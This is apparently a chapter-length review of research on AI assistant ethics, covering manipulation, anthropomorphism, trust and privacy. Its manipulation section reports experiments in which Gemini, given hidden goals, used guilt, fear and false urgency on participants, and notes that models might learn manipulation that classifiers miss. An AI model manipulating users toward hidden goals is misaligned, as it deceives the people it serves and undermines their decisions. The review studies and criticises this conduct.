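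The paper lists six mechanisms of AI persuasion and ranks them by their risk of process harm, a ranking it calls inexact. Because it doesn't give a separate remedy for each mechanism, the table pairs each one with the best-fitting remedies from chapter 9, which matches remedies to a slightly different list of mechanisms.

| Mechanism | Risk | In the renewal case | Closest remedies in chapter 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
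| Deception and lack of transparency | Higher | It invents a price rise or hides its sales goal. | Cite sources; tell the user when the assistant is trying to influence her, and how. |
| Manipulative strategies | Higher | It makes her feel guilty about leaving. | Restrict replies that bully or flatter her, or make her doubt her own memory. |
| Anthropomorphism | Intermediate | It says it will miss her. | Limit phrases such as "I feel"; avoid a human-sounding voice. |
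| Trust and rapport | Intermediate | It praises her for weeks before the renewal date. | Limit memory and how often she uses it; remind her what it doesn't know. |
| Alteration of the choice environment | Intermediate | It shows an overpriced plan to make the £10 plan look cheap. | None deals with this directly. |
| Personalisation | Lower | It describes the features she uses most. | Restrict personalisation; check ages; watch for signs of vulnerability. |

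Personalisation ranks lowest because choosing reasons that matter to the user can be part of good persuasion. But it also makes the other mechanisms more effective. For example, an assistant can target fear-based appeals at users it has identified as anxious. Many of the remedies also have drawbacks. An assistant that doesn't remember its user gains less of her trust but is also less useful to her.

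El-Sayed and colleagues also propose general tools. Developers can instruct a model not to manipulate, train a classifier to detect manipulative text, or penalise such text during training. Jigsaw, a unit of Google, has built classifiers for techniques including fearmongering and scapegoating. Training on human ratings is less reliable here, because raters may not notice manipulation or may enjoy it, as they do sycophancy. The paper does not test how well these tools reduce manipulation by an assistant.

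### The 2026 experiment

Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation*, tested Google's Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people: 3,749 in the United States, 3,590 in the United Kingdom and 2,762 in India. Each person considered a question about public policy, finance or health. Some gave their view on a policy such as police use of live facial recognition. Others divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two invented food supplements.

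The researchers randomly assigned people to one of three groups. In the first, the model had a hidden goal, such as promoting the risky fund, and was instructed to use specific manipulative techniques. In the second, it also had a hidden goal but was instructed instead not to deceive people or invent facts. People in both groups exchanged at least five rounds of messages with the model. The third group, used for comparison, read cards that also favoured one side.

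Participants rated their view from 0 to 100 before and after. Those who started on the other side counted as having "switched" if they crossed the midpoint. Those who started neutral or in agreement counted as having "strengthened" their view if they moved at least half the remaining distance to the extreme. Participants could then spend bonus money on their final choice by donating to a campaign group, investing in their chosen funds or buying a trial of the supplement. They learned only afterwards that all of these were fictitious.

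The percentages below come from the study's counts. An asterisk marks a statistically significant difference from the cards.

| Result | Told to manipulate | Hidden goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy: switched | 49%* | 46%* | 31% |
| Policy: strengthened | 56%* | 55%* | 47% |
| Policy: donated | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Finance: switched | 65%* | 62%* | 35% |
| Finance: strengthened | 49%* | 42%* | 17% |
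| Finance: invested bonus | 62%* | 60%* | 52% |
| Health: switched | 55%* | 41% | 46% |
| Health: strengthened | 59% | 50%* | 58% |
| Health: bought a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The model had its largest effect in finance. In health, people whose chatbot was given only a hidden goal were less likely to strengthen their view than people who read cards. Akbulut and colleagues suggest that the model's safeguards on health topics made its conversation duller, and participants did rate it as more repetitive and less helpful on those topics. The health cards were also unusually persuasive, perhaps because they looked like customer reviews.

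Comparing chatbots with cards shows how well the model persuades people, but it doesn't isolate manipulation, because a conversation may change more minds simply by letting people ask questions. Comparing the two chatbot groups is a better test of manipulation, since only one of those chatbots was instructed to use it. The study made 12 such comparisons, including some of whether people would sign a petition or ask to see an adviser. It found a significant difference in three: strengthened views in finance and both changes of view in health. So the instruction made the most difference in health, where the chatbot was otherwise least persuasive.

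Results in India usually differed from those in the other two countries. But this comparison pooled all the groups, so it doesn't show whether people in India responded differently to the chatbot or were, for example, more willing to spend a bonus in general.

The experiment was also limited to a single session with small sums of money, while an assistant might influence its user for years. The researchers left the effect of highly personalised techniques on vulnerable people for later study. In earlier studies of personalisation, Matz and colleagues found that messages tailored to a person's psychology were significantly more persuasive, but Hackenburg and colleagues found only small effects. Google DeepMind was testing a Google model, so an independent replication would be valuable.

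### Why frequency and success need separate tests

Akbulut and colleagues also measured how often the model tried to manipulate people in the policy conversations. Another language model checked every reply for eight techniques, including false urgency, false promises, and appeals to guilt or fear. It found at least one in 30.3% of replies when the model had instructions to manipulate, and in 8.8% when it had only a hidden goal. Yet the instructions did not make the model significantly more persuasive on policy. It persuaded 49% of its opponents to switch with them and 46% without them.

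Counting attempts therefore doesn't show how much effect they have. An assistant that tries to make its user feel guilty in every message may only annoy her, while another may get the renewal with one well-timed lie. On El-Sayed and colleagues' account, an attempt at manipulation wrongs the user even if it fails. Developers can count attempts in a model's replies before release, but they need experiments with people to measure how often those attempts succeed.

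People were less likely to adopt the model's view in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged another group or cast doubt on sources such as the news. These correlations are weak and don't show what caused what. The model may, for instance, have appealed to fear mainly when someone was already resisting. The researchers also revised the correlations after correcting an error in how they had filtered the data.

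The findings complicate the prediction that a manipulative process leads to bad outcomes, but they don't refute it. Changing one's mind about facial recognition isn't in itself harmful, and the researchers couldn't ethically cause real harm.

### A warning, a nudge and an accident

Suppose a user mentions that a mole has changed shape, and his assistant tells him that it could be cancer and that waiting could be fatal. He is frightened and sees a doctor. Akbulut and colleagues count an appeal to fear as manipulative only if it exaggerates or invents a danger, so this accurate warning doesn't qualify. His fear is also a reasonable response to the facts and helps him decide well. But an assistant can manipulate someone without saying anything false. If it repeated the warning every hour, or left out that most such moles are harmless, it could make him far more afraid than the danger justified.

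Another user wants to run three mornings a week, so he asks his assistant to nag him and to tell his sister whenever he skips a run. This works partly through embarrassment, which isn't a reason to run. But he chose the method and can cancel it, and it helps him carry out his own decision. El-Sayed and colleagues count the use of a bias as manipulation only if it is likely to damage a person's decision-making, and this arrangement seems to improve his. Chapter 9 similarly allows that assistants may use advance commitments to help people reach long-term goals. However, he agreed only to the nagging and the reports to his sister, so his consent wouldn't permit the assistant to mock his body, even if that got him to run.

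Manipulation can also arise without anyone intending it. For example, a developer might reward its assistant for subscription renewals, and the assistant might learn in training to mention loneliness to users who live alone. Many philosophers define manipulation as intentional, so this may not meet their definitions. El-Sayed and colleagues avoid the problem by defining manipulative *outputs*, which need only be likely to influence people in the wrong way. The 2026 study describes manipulation as deliberate, but its counts are based on what the model wrote, regardless of why. Judging outputs is more useful for protecting users, because a tactic can harm them whether or not anyone planned it. Intent still matters for blame, and a developer can't claim the behavior is accidental if it finds the pattern in its logs and does nothing.

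In additional conversations with simulated users, the study's checking model found manipulative techniques in 64.5% of replies when the chatbot had instructions to manipulate, 22.3% when it had only a hidden goal, and 1.9% when its task was to help the user decide. A goal of persuading people thus seems to lead to manipulation even without instructions to manipulate. Google has tended to describe the risk as one of misuse. King (2026) presented the study that way in *Protecting people from harmful manipulation*, and the definition of harmful manipulation that Google adopted in 2025, quoted in WUSF's *Harmful manipulation* (2025), also describes misuse. But giving a chatbot an ordinary sales target doesn't fit that description well.

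### Can anyone draw the line?

One possible objection is that nobody can reliably separate persuasion from manipulation. El-Sayed and colleagues themselves call the distinction "hard to sustain in practice", giving the example of a fitness coach who cites the proven benefits of exercise while shaming a client about his body. Psychologists have also shown that people rarely reason as ideally as "rational persuasion" suggests, and emotions often carry information that a good decision needs.

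The 2026 study includes data on this objection. The checking model agreed with experts on 94.8% of a set of clear examples, but matched human labels on only 57.3% of a harder set that included borderline cases. In another small test on hard cases, experts agreed only slightly with the checking model (0.15 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance) and no more than chance with laypeople (−0.046). The 8.8% figure could therefore change considerably with a different judge. The gap between 8.8% and 30.3% is more dependable, because the same checking model assessed both groups.

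The best reply is that developers can prohibit particular techniques without a complete definition of manipulation. For example, anyone with access to the price list can check whether the price doubles on Saturday. The considerations in chapter 9 also help when it is unclear whether something counts as manipulation. If the assistant hid its goal, chose a moment when the user was anxious and left her paying for something she doesn't need, the developer should stop it even if philosophers disagree about what to call it.

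This reply works less well for subtle influence, where a technique is hard to name and no single message is false. Training could make the problem worse, because if developers penalise only the manipulation that a classifier recognises, a model may learn forms that the classifier misses. Experiments with people could still show that a model was unusually persuasive, but someone would then have to work out whether it had persuaded them with good reasons.

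## Assistants that seem human

People respond to an assistant partly based on what they think it is. If it has a friendly voice and remembers a user's name, the user may treat a commercial product's advice like advice from a friend. Chapter 10 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants*, by Canfer Akbulut, Verena Rieser and colleagues, covers *anthropomorphism*, attributing human qualities to something that isn't human. The same five researchers condensed the chapter into a conference paper, *All Too Human?* (Akbulut, Weidinger and colleagues, 2024).

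### Features, attributions and claims

Suppose a widower who lives alone has an assistant that pays his bills and reminds him to take his heart pills. It speaks in a warm voice, which is a human-like *feature*. After a few weeks he believes it looks forward to their mornings together, which is an *attribution*. One day it tells him it slept badly because it was worrying about him, which is a *false claim*, since software doesn't sleep.

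Each of these can occur without the others. A satnav has a human voice, but few drivers think it has feelings. People get angry with printers, which hardly resemble humans. A chatbot may claim to have grown up in Leeds without the user believing it. *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* (2026) similarly distinguishes how a system behaves from what people perceive. The distinction matters because developers can change features and claims directly but can only influence attributions.

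An assistant's claims about sleep or childhood are plainly false, but its claims about feelings are harder to judge because researchers still disagree about whether an AI could be conscious. "I'm sad to hear that" is unsupported, even if nobody can prove it false. A model trained on human writing could produce the sentence without feeling anything, so it misleads the widower if he takes it as evidence that the assistant cares about him.

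### Why people respond even when they know better

Akbulut and colleagues draw on a 2007 theory by Nicholas Epley and other psychologists about why people see nonhuman things as human. People know more about humans than about anything else, so they use that knowledge to interpret unfamiliar things. They also want to predict what those things will do, and they want company. In one experiment, researchers made some people more aware of their own loneliness, and those people saw a vaguely humanoid robot as more human.

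The response is largely involuntary. In studies published in 1994, Clifford Nass and colleagues found that people were polite to computers and applied gender stereotypes to them, even though they knew they were dealing with machines. Later research suggests that how socially people behave toward a technology depends on the cues it gives them. An "I am an AI" notice can therefore correct the widower's beliefs and still leave much of his reaction unchanged.

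A realistic voice gives people a stronger sense of company than a synthetic one, and more emotional trust. Fluent speech makes an assistant seem more competent, so people are more likely to give it more tasks. First-person phrases such as "I think" suggest a speaker with a point of view, and expressions of emotion suggest that the speaker has something at stake. Remembering details about a user adds to the effect, because people usually do this for those who matter to them.

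Developers choose some of these cues, such as a name or the "typing" icon familiar from private messages. Others come from the training data. Akbulut and colleagues cite an analysis that found that a fifth of the dialogues in commonly used datasets contain statements that would be anthropomorphic if an AI made them, such as claiming to have cried at a film. Developers who want an assistant to avoid such statements have to train it not to make them.

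### From a friendly voice to a lost decision

Akbulut and colleagues expect most near-term harm to come through trust and emotional attachment. They accept trust that matches what an assistant can do, but worry about trust that comes from feeling close to it, because closeness is no evidence that its answers are right.

The widower first tells the assistant about his pills because it needs this information. It replies sympathetically, so he also tells it about his debts and a quarrel with his daughter. Users of companion chatbots have reported sharing things they would normally tell only a close friend, partner or relative, and sympathetic replies may lead them to share more. The company now holds what the widower said, and he may be unable to withdraw it.

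Next, the widower asks whether he can skip the pills while he has a cold. He is fond of the assistant, so he is less likely to check its answer and catch a mistake. Eventually he lets it decide which bills to pay and whether to answer his daughter. Akbulut and colleagues hold that a user who defers this much loses autonomy even if nobody intended to manipulate him. That seems too strong as a general rule, since people leave decisions to accountants and remain autonomous. But the widower has delegated out of affection, without judging whether the assistant makes these decisions well, and he may find it hard to take them back.

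If the widower believes the assistant has feelings, he may also feel guilty about neglecting it and cut short a visit to his daughter. Some Replika users have described guilt of this kind. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) reviews the risks, including confusion about responsibility. The widower might, for example, blame the assistant for a missed payment when only its developer can compensate him.

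The evidence for this path comes from separate studies of robots, voice assistants and companion apps, many of which relied on users' self-reports. Chapter 10 calls for studies that follow people over longer periods. Some of the evidence also suggests the opposite effect. Human-like robots in health care may make patients feel ashamed and therefore less willing to share important information, and some people like talking to an AI because it doesn't judge them. Users who feel embarrassed in front of a more human assistant might therefore tell it less.

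The chapter's longer-term predictions are more speculative. If assistants come to do most things as well as people, it may seem less useful to distinguish humans from human-like machines, and some people may stop doing so. Users might also come to prefer assistants to other people, then find these relationships unfulfilling because the assistant can't truly return their affection. The three-week trial of sycophantic chatbots found no drop in the time people spent with others, but three weeks is too short to test a prediction about society. Akbulut and colleagues call these risks hypothetical and say they can't guide development on their own.

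*All Too Human?* makes nearly the same argument as the chapter, but more cautiously. It describes the effects of anthropomorphic AI as "often benign". It says that people "may" attribute beliefs and emotions to things that barely resemble humans, where the chapter said that they "readily" do. It also omits the chapter's comparison with how smartphones changed social life. Its most useful contribution to later research was a list of 19 human-like features, from personal pronouns to realistic movement, because other researchers could turn it into a test.

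### What AnthroBench measured

*Multi-turn Evaluation of Anthropomorphic Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Ibrahim, Akbulut and colleagues, 2025) introduces such a test, AnthroBench, which covers 14 behaviours that can appear in text. The examples below come from the earlier catalogue.

| Category | Behaviours scored | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Claims to be a person | Sentience, personal history, personal relationships, first-person pronouns | "I used to live in Shanghai when I was younger" |
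| Inner states | Desires, emotions, agency | "I've always wanted to write a novel" |
| Claims to have a body | Physical form, movement, sensory input | "I haven't eaten or slept since yesterday" |
| Building a relationship | Empathy, validating the user's feelings or opinions, claiming similar experiences, naming a friendship or romance | "You're my best friend" |

The researchers tested mid-2024 versions of Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Mistral Large. They wrote 120 opening messages, such as a question about the model's favourite childhood activity, and adapted each to eight situations, including planning a trip, looking for a new career, recovering from burnout and trying to make friends with the chatbot. Another copy of Gemini 1.5 Pro played the user and continued each of the 960 conversations for five exchanges, which produced 4,800 replies from each model.

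Three language models then checked each reply for 13 of the behaviours, and a behaviour counted as present if at least two models found it. The researchers counted pronouns with a simple program. To check the method, they also asked crowdworkers to rate human-likeness on a five-point scale, and the simulated user scored 4.46 and the tested models 3.47. In another check, the three models that looked for behaviours agreed with human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another.

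All four models behaved similarly. Relationship-building was the most common category, and validation and first-person pronouns were the only behaviours that appeared in more than half of each model's replies. The models showed more human-like behaviour in conversations about friendship and life coaching than in those about careers and planning. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that developers' training methods discourage claims about family or childhood but encourage friendliness. Such training doesn't always succeed. In one published example, a model that was asked how it handled uncomfortable situations replied that it took deep breaths and, if things got overwhelming, stepped outside for a few minutes.

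For nine of the 14 behaviours, at least half of first appearances came after the model's opening reply, so a test that stops after one reply would miss many of them. This doesn't show that models become more human-like as a conversation goes on, because a behaviour with a constant 10% chance of appearing in each reply would still make about three-quarters of its first appearances in replies two to five.

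A second analysis gives some evidence that human-like behaviour builds up during a conversation. After a reply with such behaviour, the next was more likely to contain it too, especially claims about inner states or a body. The subject may explain some of this, since a conversation about childhood, for example, invites personal claims throughout.

To find out whether these behaviours affect people, the researchers had 1,101 adults talk to Gemini 1.5 Pro for 10 to 20 minutes. They randomly assigned each person to a version instructed to show many of the behaviours or one instructed to show few. Participants rated the first version 4 out of 5 for human-likeness and the second 3.25. Participants also wrote short descriptions of the chatbot, and a language model scored whether human or non-human pronouns would fit each description better. The median description favoured human pronouns by about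 four to one for the first version and still by about three to one for the second.

This experiment supports the link between features and attributions, but the researchers didn't measure whether people shared more secrets or followed worse advice. They also varied all the behaviours together, so a developer can't use the results to decide which ones to remove first. AnthroBench uses only English and doesn't cover voice or memory of past conversations. Many of its opening messages were designed to draw out human-like replies, so its counts don't reflect how often such replies occur in everyday use.

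The four tested models are now more than two years old. Ibrahim and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro in a later check, but only to play the user, so the results don't measure how human-like that model is. Kirk and colleagues' newer tests suggest that typical models from 2025 were still moderately relationship-seeking, but they cover only one part of the subject. AnthroBench is public, so Google or anyone else with access could run it on current versions of Gemini.

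### The case for a human-like assistant

Besides the risks, *Anthropomorphic Behaviors of AI* lists benefits, including more natural and engaging conversations, comfort and motivation. Voice assistants are useful to someone whose hands are full, and more so to someone who can't see a screen. The widower may take his pills more reliably because he likes the voice that reminds him.

Few of these benefits depend on false claims. A blind user needs the assistant to speak, but gains nothing from hearing it claim that it slept badly. An assistant can use its memory to mention that the widower's notes list a penicillin allergy, without implying that it has been thinking about him. It can also say "that sounds hard" instead of "I'm heartbroken for you". Some users will find the second reply more comforting, but only if they are deceived into believing it.

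Removing every human-like phrase would also remove some useful warnings. Chapter 9 recommends limiting phrases such as "I think", although Ibrahim and colleagues consider first-person pronouns relatively innocuous. If the assistant drops "I think" from "I think the pharmacy closes at six", the widower loses the warning that it may be wrong. It would be better for the assistant to say "The pharmacy's website says six, but it may be out of date", because then he knows why he should check.

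Users' freedom is a stronger argument for human-like design. An adult may want a companion with a name and an invented childhood, much as he might want a novel. If he knows the childhood is fiction, the assistant isn't deceiving him about it. Nass's studies show that people treat a computer socially even when they know it is a computer. But audiences also cry at films they know are fiction, and few people would say those audiences have lost their autonomy.

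Unlike a film, however, an assistant can learn a user's secrets and pay his bills, and the company behind it may profit when he trusts it too much. Developers could reasonably offer a human-like character that users can turn on and off, and have the assistant speak more plainly when the subject is money or medicine. People who choose such a character may often be lonely, and loneliness makes people more likely to attribute a mind to it. That is a reason to watch for harm, but lonely adults can still make their own decisions. Kirk and colleagues found no measurable improvement in emotional health from relationship-seeking chatbots, so companies shouldn't sell these characters as a treatment for loneliness.

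Akbulut and colleagues report a near-consensus that an assistant should make clear that it is an AI, whatever character the user chooses for it. They argue that concealing this harms users' autonomy, because users then decide how to act without knowing what they are dealing with. They also expect disclosure to reduce overreliance, and cite a study in which people were less willing to endorse health messages labeled as AI-generated. But those messages promoted vaccination, so the label may have reduced trust in good advice. Akbulut and colleagues also suggest briefly delaying an assistant's advice so that the user thinks about the question first. This could reduce overreliance without making the assistant less friendly.

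### Training a model to deny having a mind

Live Science's *Google scientists removed a critical 'consciousness safeguard' from AI models* reports that companies widely train general-purpose chatbots not to claim consciousness. The aim is to prevent false claims, but the training may also affect what a model says about other minds.

Kim, Street and colleagues (2026) studied this possibility in *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs*, a preprint from Google's Paradigms of Intelligence team. Geoff Keeling, who co-wrote several chapters of the 2024 report, is one of the preprint's senior authors. The researchers asked three small open models to what extent various things have minds, then compared the answers with those of 500 US residents. They also tested two kinds of altered models, one in which safety training no longer had its usual effect and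 one that tended to claim it was conscious.

| Average rating of mind, 0 to 10 | People | Ordinary models | Without the effect of safety training | Claiming consciousness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Animals | 6.25 | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 |
| Chatbots | 2.57 | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 |
| Other natural things, such as the ocean | 2.36 | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 |
| Technology | 1.86 | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 |
| The model itself | Not asked | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 |

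The ordinary models differed clearly from people only on animals. Kim and colleagues write that safety training also makes models underrate the minds of chatbots, technology and natural things, but the ordinary models were very close to the human average on those, and both alterations moved them much further from it. "Restores human beliefs" therefore fairly describes some of the results, but not the ones for these three categories.

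The alterations brought the models closer to Americans' answers on 95 survey questions about religion, values, feelings, hope and freedom. For example, most people leaned towards believing in life after death, as did the models that claimed consciousness, while the ordinary models leaned strongly against it. Kim and colleagues worry that safety training makes models worse at representing widespread beliefs, though an assistant can discuss a user's faith well without sharing it. The alterations did not significantly change scores on tests of *theory of mind*, the ability to work out what other people think and want. *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (2026), a closely related paper, likewise reports that this ability is separate from a model's claims about its own mind. It also reports that safety-trained models underrate the minds of animals.

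Neither alteration proves that training a model to deny consciousness causes the low ratings for animals. Safety training also teaches a model to refuse harmful requests, so removing its effect changes much more than the model's statements about itself. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't tested whether the denial is the cause. The models were Llama-3-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B, which are far smaller than the models behind leading assistants, and none was Gemini. Answers to a questionnaire also don't show how an assistant would treat an animal's interests when giving advice.

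The result for animals still deserves a follow-up, because there is good evidence that many animals have minds. A user might ask an assistant whether a crab feels pain before he boils it, and training the assistant not to exaggerate its own feelings shouldn't also make it play down the crab's pain. Developers could check by asking a model the same questions about animals before and after the training. They could also teach the model to reject specific false claims about itself, such as that it slept badly, and to treat consciousness in AI and in animals as separate questions with different evidence.

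## When trust in an assistant is justified, and what it may disclose

A warm voice may lead people to trust an assistant without giving them a good reason to. Chapter 12 of *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* covers what would give them one, and *Should Users Trust Advanced AI Assistants?* (Manzini, Keeling and colleagues, 2024) develops this into an account of *justified trust*. Chapter 13, by Andrew Trask and colleagues, covers privacy. Trust affects privacy because people who trust an assistant tell it more and let it read their email, and it can then pass on what it has learned.

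### Competence and alignment

Users can trust an assistant, its developer, or both. *Competence trust* is the belief that a party has the skill to do what it is supposed to do. *Alignment trust* is the belief that the party acts in line with the user's interests and values.

Suppose a user has saved £20,000 for a house deposit, which she will need in 18 months, and lets an assistant manage the money.

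| | Competence | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | Justified. Independent testers watched it make 10,000 transfers, and 9,998 were correct. | Not justified. Its training rewarded high returns, so it moves £8,000 of her deposit into shares that could fall before she buys. |
| Developer | Justified. It has a long record in financial software, and outside experts have tested its security. | Partly justified. It charges a flat £5 a month and earns nothing from the investments, but it failed to notice what its training rewarded. |

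Accurate weekly transfers are evidence only of the assistant's competence, though the user may take them as a sign that it serves her interests. If a fund manager began paying the developer £100 for each new customer, the transfers would be just as accurate, but she would have less reason to trust the developer's motives. Good motives alone would not protect her deposit either. Manzini and colleagues argue that a developer deserves alignment trust only if it also has the competence to build an assistant that serves its users.

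Manzini and colleagues call trust justified when a person's evidence gives her good reason to think the other party is trustworthy. Her trust can therefore be justified even if the other party is untrustworthy, for instance if she relied on a convincing forged audit. Her evidence also covers only certain tasks, so thousands of correct transfers don't give her reason to trust the assistant's advice on inheritance tax.

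### Calibration

Trust is *well calibrated* when it matches what the assistant can do and whose aims it serves. Suppose a user asks 100 questions about money, the assistant answers 80 correctly, and she accepts 95 of the answers. Even if all five answers she rejects are wrong, she still accepts 15 wrong ones. If she can't tell right answers from wrong ones, she will on average accept 19 wrong answers and reject four right ones.

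She needs to know which answers to doubt. If she accepted 80% of them at random, she would accept 16 wrong answers and reject 16 right ones, which is more mistakes in total than if she accepted them all. Suppose half her questions are about interest rates, where the assistant gets 49 out of 50 right, and half are about tax, where it gets 31 out of 50 right. If she accepts the interest rate answers and has an accountant check the tax answers, she may act on only one wrong answer.

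Users often lack the expertise to spot such differences, especially in fields like finance where they most want help. Even well-calibrated trust can become outdated, because an update may let an assistant that only offered advice make payments. Chapter 12 cites a review which found that trust in robots tends to start low and grow with use, while trust in virtual assistants tends to start high and fall. New users may therefore be the most likely to trust an assistant too much.

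Too little trust is also a problem. A user who rejects every answer loses the 80 good ones. Manzini and colleagues add that distrust may be concentrated among older people and communities that earlier technologies have harmed, so it could widen existing inequalities.

### Can anyone trust a machine?

Some philosophers say that people can rely on a machine but can't trust it. Reliance is a prediction based on past performance. Trust also involves expectations about motives or commitments, which is why a client feels betrayed if her financial adviser secretly takes a commission, but only annoyed if her calculator breaks. Stamatiou and Karakonstantis argue in *Should You Trust Your Voice Assistant?* that talk of trust in voice assistants is misplaced.

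Manzini and colleagues agree that an AI system has no motives and can't literally betray anyone, but they still defend using the word "trust" for assistants. Trust in an assistant can derive from trust in the people who built and tested it. Many users also feel that they trust an assistant even though they know it is software, and this can leave them vulnerable. Manzini and colleagues add that AI systems are often too unpredictable for mere reliance, and that uncertainty is part of trust. This last argument is weaker, because people can rely on something uncertain without trusting it, as farmers do with rain.

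*Caveat usor* (2023) takes a middle position. It argues that some kinds of trust require motives that AI lacks, but that trust can also be an unquestioning attitude, in which a person stops checking whether someone or something is doing its job. The saver trusts her assistant in this sense when she stops reading her statements. Calibration matters here even if philosophers don't call her attitude trust.

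The objection is still useful because it directs attention to the people responsible. If the shares fall, the saver can complain to the company, but she can't hold the software to account. Chapter 12 accepts that talk of "trustworthy AI" can hide who is responsible.

Philosophers also distinguish trust from *confidence*, which depends on outside safeguards. A patient may know nothing about her surgeon's motives but feel confident because the law requires a licence and the hospital has rules. Some argue that people should rely on such safeguards whenever they can't know the other side's motives and its interests may conflict with theirs, as is the case for most users of a commercial assistant.

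### Evidence from design, company practice and outside governance

Manzini and colleagues want safeguards, and evidence of them, at three levels. The more evidence users have, the less they need to trust, although some uncertainty will remain with systems this complex.

One level is the assistant's *design*. The savings assistant could be built to pause every month until the user has reviewed its actions, and to require her approval before moving more than £1,000. Developers also need to study how people respond to the assistant, since calling it an "expert" may raise trust without improving its advice. Friendliness is acceptable if it doesn't mislead. For example, a maths tutor may encourage a child to work harder.

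*Company practice* includes internal test teams independent of the product's builders, monitoring after release, and documents that state what the assistant shouldn't be used for. Companies can also make claims precise enough to disprove. "We put savers first" is too vague, but an auditor could disprove "we receive no payment from any fund we recommend" by finding a payment in the accounts, though finding none wouldn't quite prove the claim.

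*Outside governance* is needed because companies have commercial interests and may keep internal processes secret. A company can improve its reputation immediately by signing a voluntary commitment, and often faces few consequences for breaking it. Regulators and independent auditors can check a company's claims, and the law can let users seek compensation. If one company built the model and another built the savings app, the law also has to settle which is liable for the saver's losses.

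Manzini and colleagues leave open how much evidence is enough. They also note that much of the documentation is written for experts, so it helps the saver only if someone explains it to her.

### Privacy as contextual integrity

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum proposed *contextual integrity*, the view that a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of its setting. *Loose Lips* (2026) gives the example of medical data, which a patient may expect to share with a doctor but not with a bank's loan officer. An older view divides information into private and public, and holds that people should control the private part. Nissenbaum found this inadequate for cameras in public places, which can invade the privacy of people who are already in public view.

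*The Claws in Plain Sight* (2026) describes an information flow by its sender, recipient, the person it concerns, the type of information and the conditions for sharing it. *Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants* (Ghalebikesabi, Bagdasaryan and colleagues, 2024) treats a flow as appropriate if at least one norm allows it and none forbids it. These are widely accepted social norms rather than one user's preferences, so they also protect people who never agreed to use the assistant.

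Suppose a user asks an AI assistant to book a medical appointment about severe headaches. The assistant can read her email, calendar and health records, and finds a slot at 10 a.m. on Tuesday.

| Recipient | What the assistant may disclose | What it should withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Clinic | Her name, date of birth, phone number, symptoms and current medication | Her salary, her religion and her partner's depression |
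| Employer | That she will be away on Tuesday morning | The headaches and the name of the clinic |
| A colleague's assistant, which is arranging a meeting | That she is free on Tuesday after 1 p.m. | That she has a medical appointment |

An assistant also fails its user if it tells the clinic too little. If it omits a drug she takes, the doctor may prescribe another that reacts badly with it. Chapter 13 calls this *undersharing* and gives the more serious example of an assistant that sees its user collapse but doesn't tell the emergency services where she is.

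The employer may require proof of the appointment before it grants paid leave. The assistant should then ask the user before sharing any, because she may prefer to take a day's holiday. Access to her calendar doesn't give the assistant permission to disclose what is in it. *Capable but Careless* (2026) points out that an agent may be able to see a personal entry that isn't appropriate to share with a manager.

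The colleague's assistant may ask why Tuesday morning is impossible, but it doesn't need to know. *MNC* (2026) describes a similar case, in which a scheduling system needs one workable time but may still ask why each person is absent. In chapter 13's example of *oversharing*, two assistants are choosing a restaurant, and one reveals that the restaurant must be near the sexual health clinic where its user's partner has an appointment, though the partner took no part in the conversation.

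An assistant may also infer things that nobody told it. It might guess from the user's purchases and cancelled plans that she is pregnant. Chapter 13 leaves open whether assistants may disclose such inferences and how they should mark them as guesses. In this case, the assistant should ask her before disclosing the guess, because a wrong guess could affect her treatment, and she may want to share the news herself if she is pregnant.

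People also disagree about the norms. Giving someone's name and contact details to the emergency services may seem harmless to many people but threatening to communities that have had bad experiences with the state. An assistant could usually mention the appointment to a user's husband safely, but doing so could endanger her if he is abusive.

The developer may also want to use the conversation about her headaches to train its models, although she shared the information only to get an appointment. Chapter 13 distinguishes *input privacy*, which lets a system process her data without giving anyone a copy to reuse, from *output privacy*, which prevents others from reconstructing the data from a model's answers. One way to protect output privacy, *differential privacy*, adds random noise so that the trained model behaves almost the same whether or not her data was included. More noise protects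 her better but reduces how much the model learns.

### An early test with online forms

Borja Balle, who co-wrote chapter 13, worked with Ghalebikesabi and colleagues to test whether an assistant could follow such norms when filling in forms. The test covered 14 situations, including a medical appointment, a job application and a newsletter subscription, and 51 types of personal information. Eight people judged whether each type was necessary in each situation. The researchers also considered US laws that require or forbid disclosure. About a quarter of the combinations remained uncertain, and in those cases the assistant was supposed to ask the user.

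Gemini Ultra generated the forms and the users' fictional personal details. The researchers then measured *utility*, the share of necessary fields that the assistant filled in correctly, and *leakage*, the share of unnecessary fields that it filled in. For example, an assistant that correctly fills in three of four necessary fields and also fills in one of three unnecessary fields has a utility of 75% and a leakage of 33%.

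"Operationalizing Contextual Integrity in Privacy-Conscious Assistants" compares several designs for an assistant that fills in forms. In the simplest, one model decides what to share while filling in the form. In the others, a separate check decides what to share before the model fills in the form. The most elaborate check identifies the sender, recipient, type of information, person concerned and context before deciding.

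| What decides (leakage / utility) | Gemini Ultra | Gemini Pro | Mistral Small |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model filling in the form | 21% / 79% | 46% / 71% | 77% / 72% |
| Separate check, yes or no | 3% / 82% | 1% / 66% | 38% / 84% |
| Separate check with reasons | 2% / 79% | 0% / 56% | 27% / 79% |
| Separate check using contextual integrity | 1% / 86% | 4% / 72% | 6% / 81% |

For both Gemini models, most of the improvement in privacy came from adding any separate check. Basing the check on contextual integrity made a small further difference for Gemini Ultra. For Gemini Pro, it increased utility but allowed slightly more leakage than the other checks. It helped the small Mistral model much more, reducing leakage to 6%, compared with 38% under the yes-or-no check.

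An assistant can also leak little because it shares too little. The contextual-integrity check leaked no health details but let through only 25% of the necessary ones. An assistant like this would probably keep the headaches from the employer, but might fail to tell the clinic about the user's medication.

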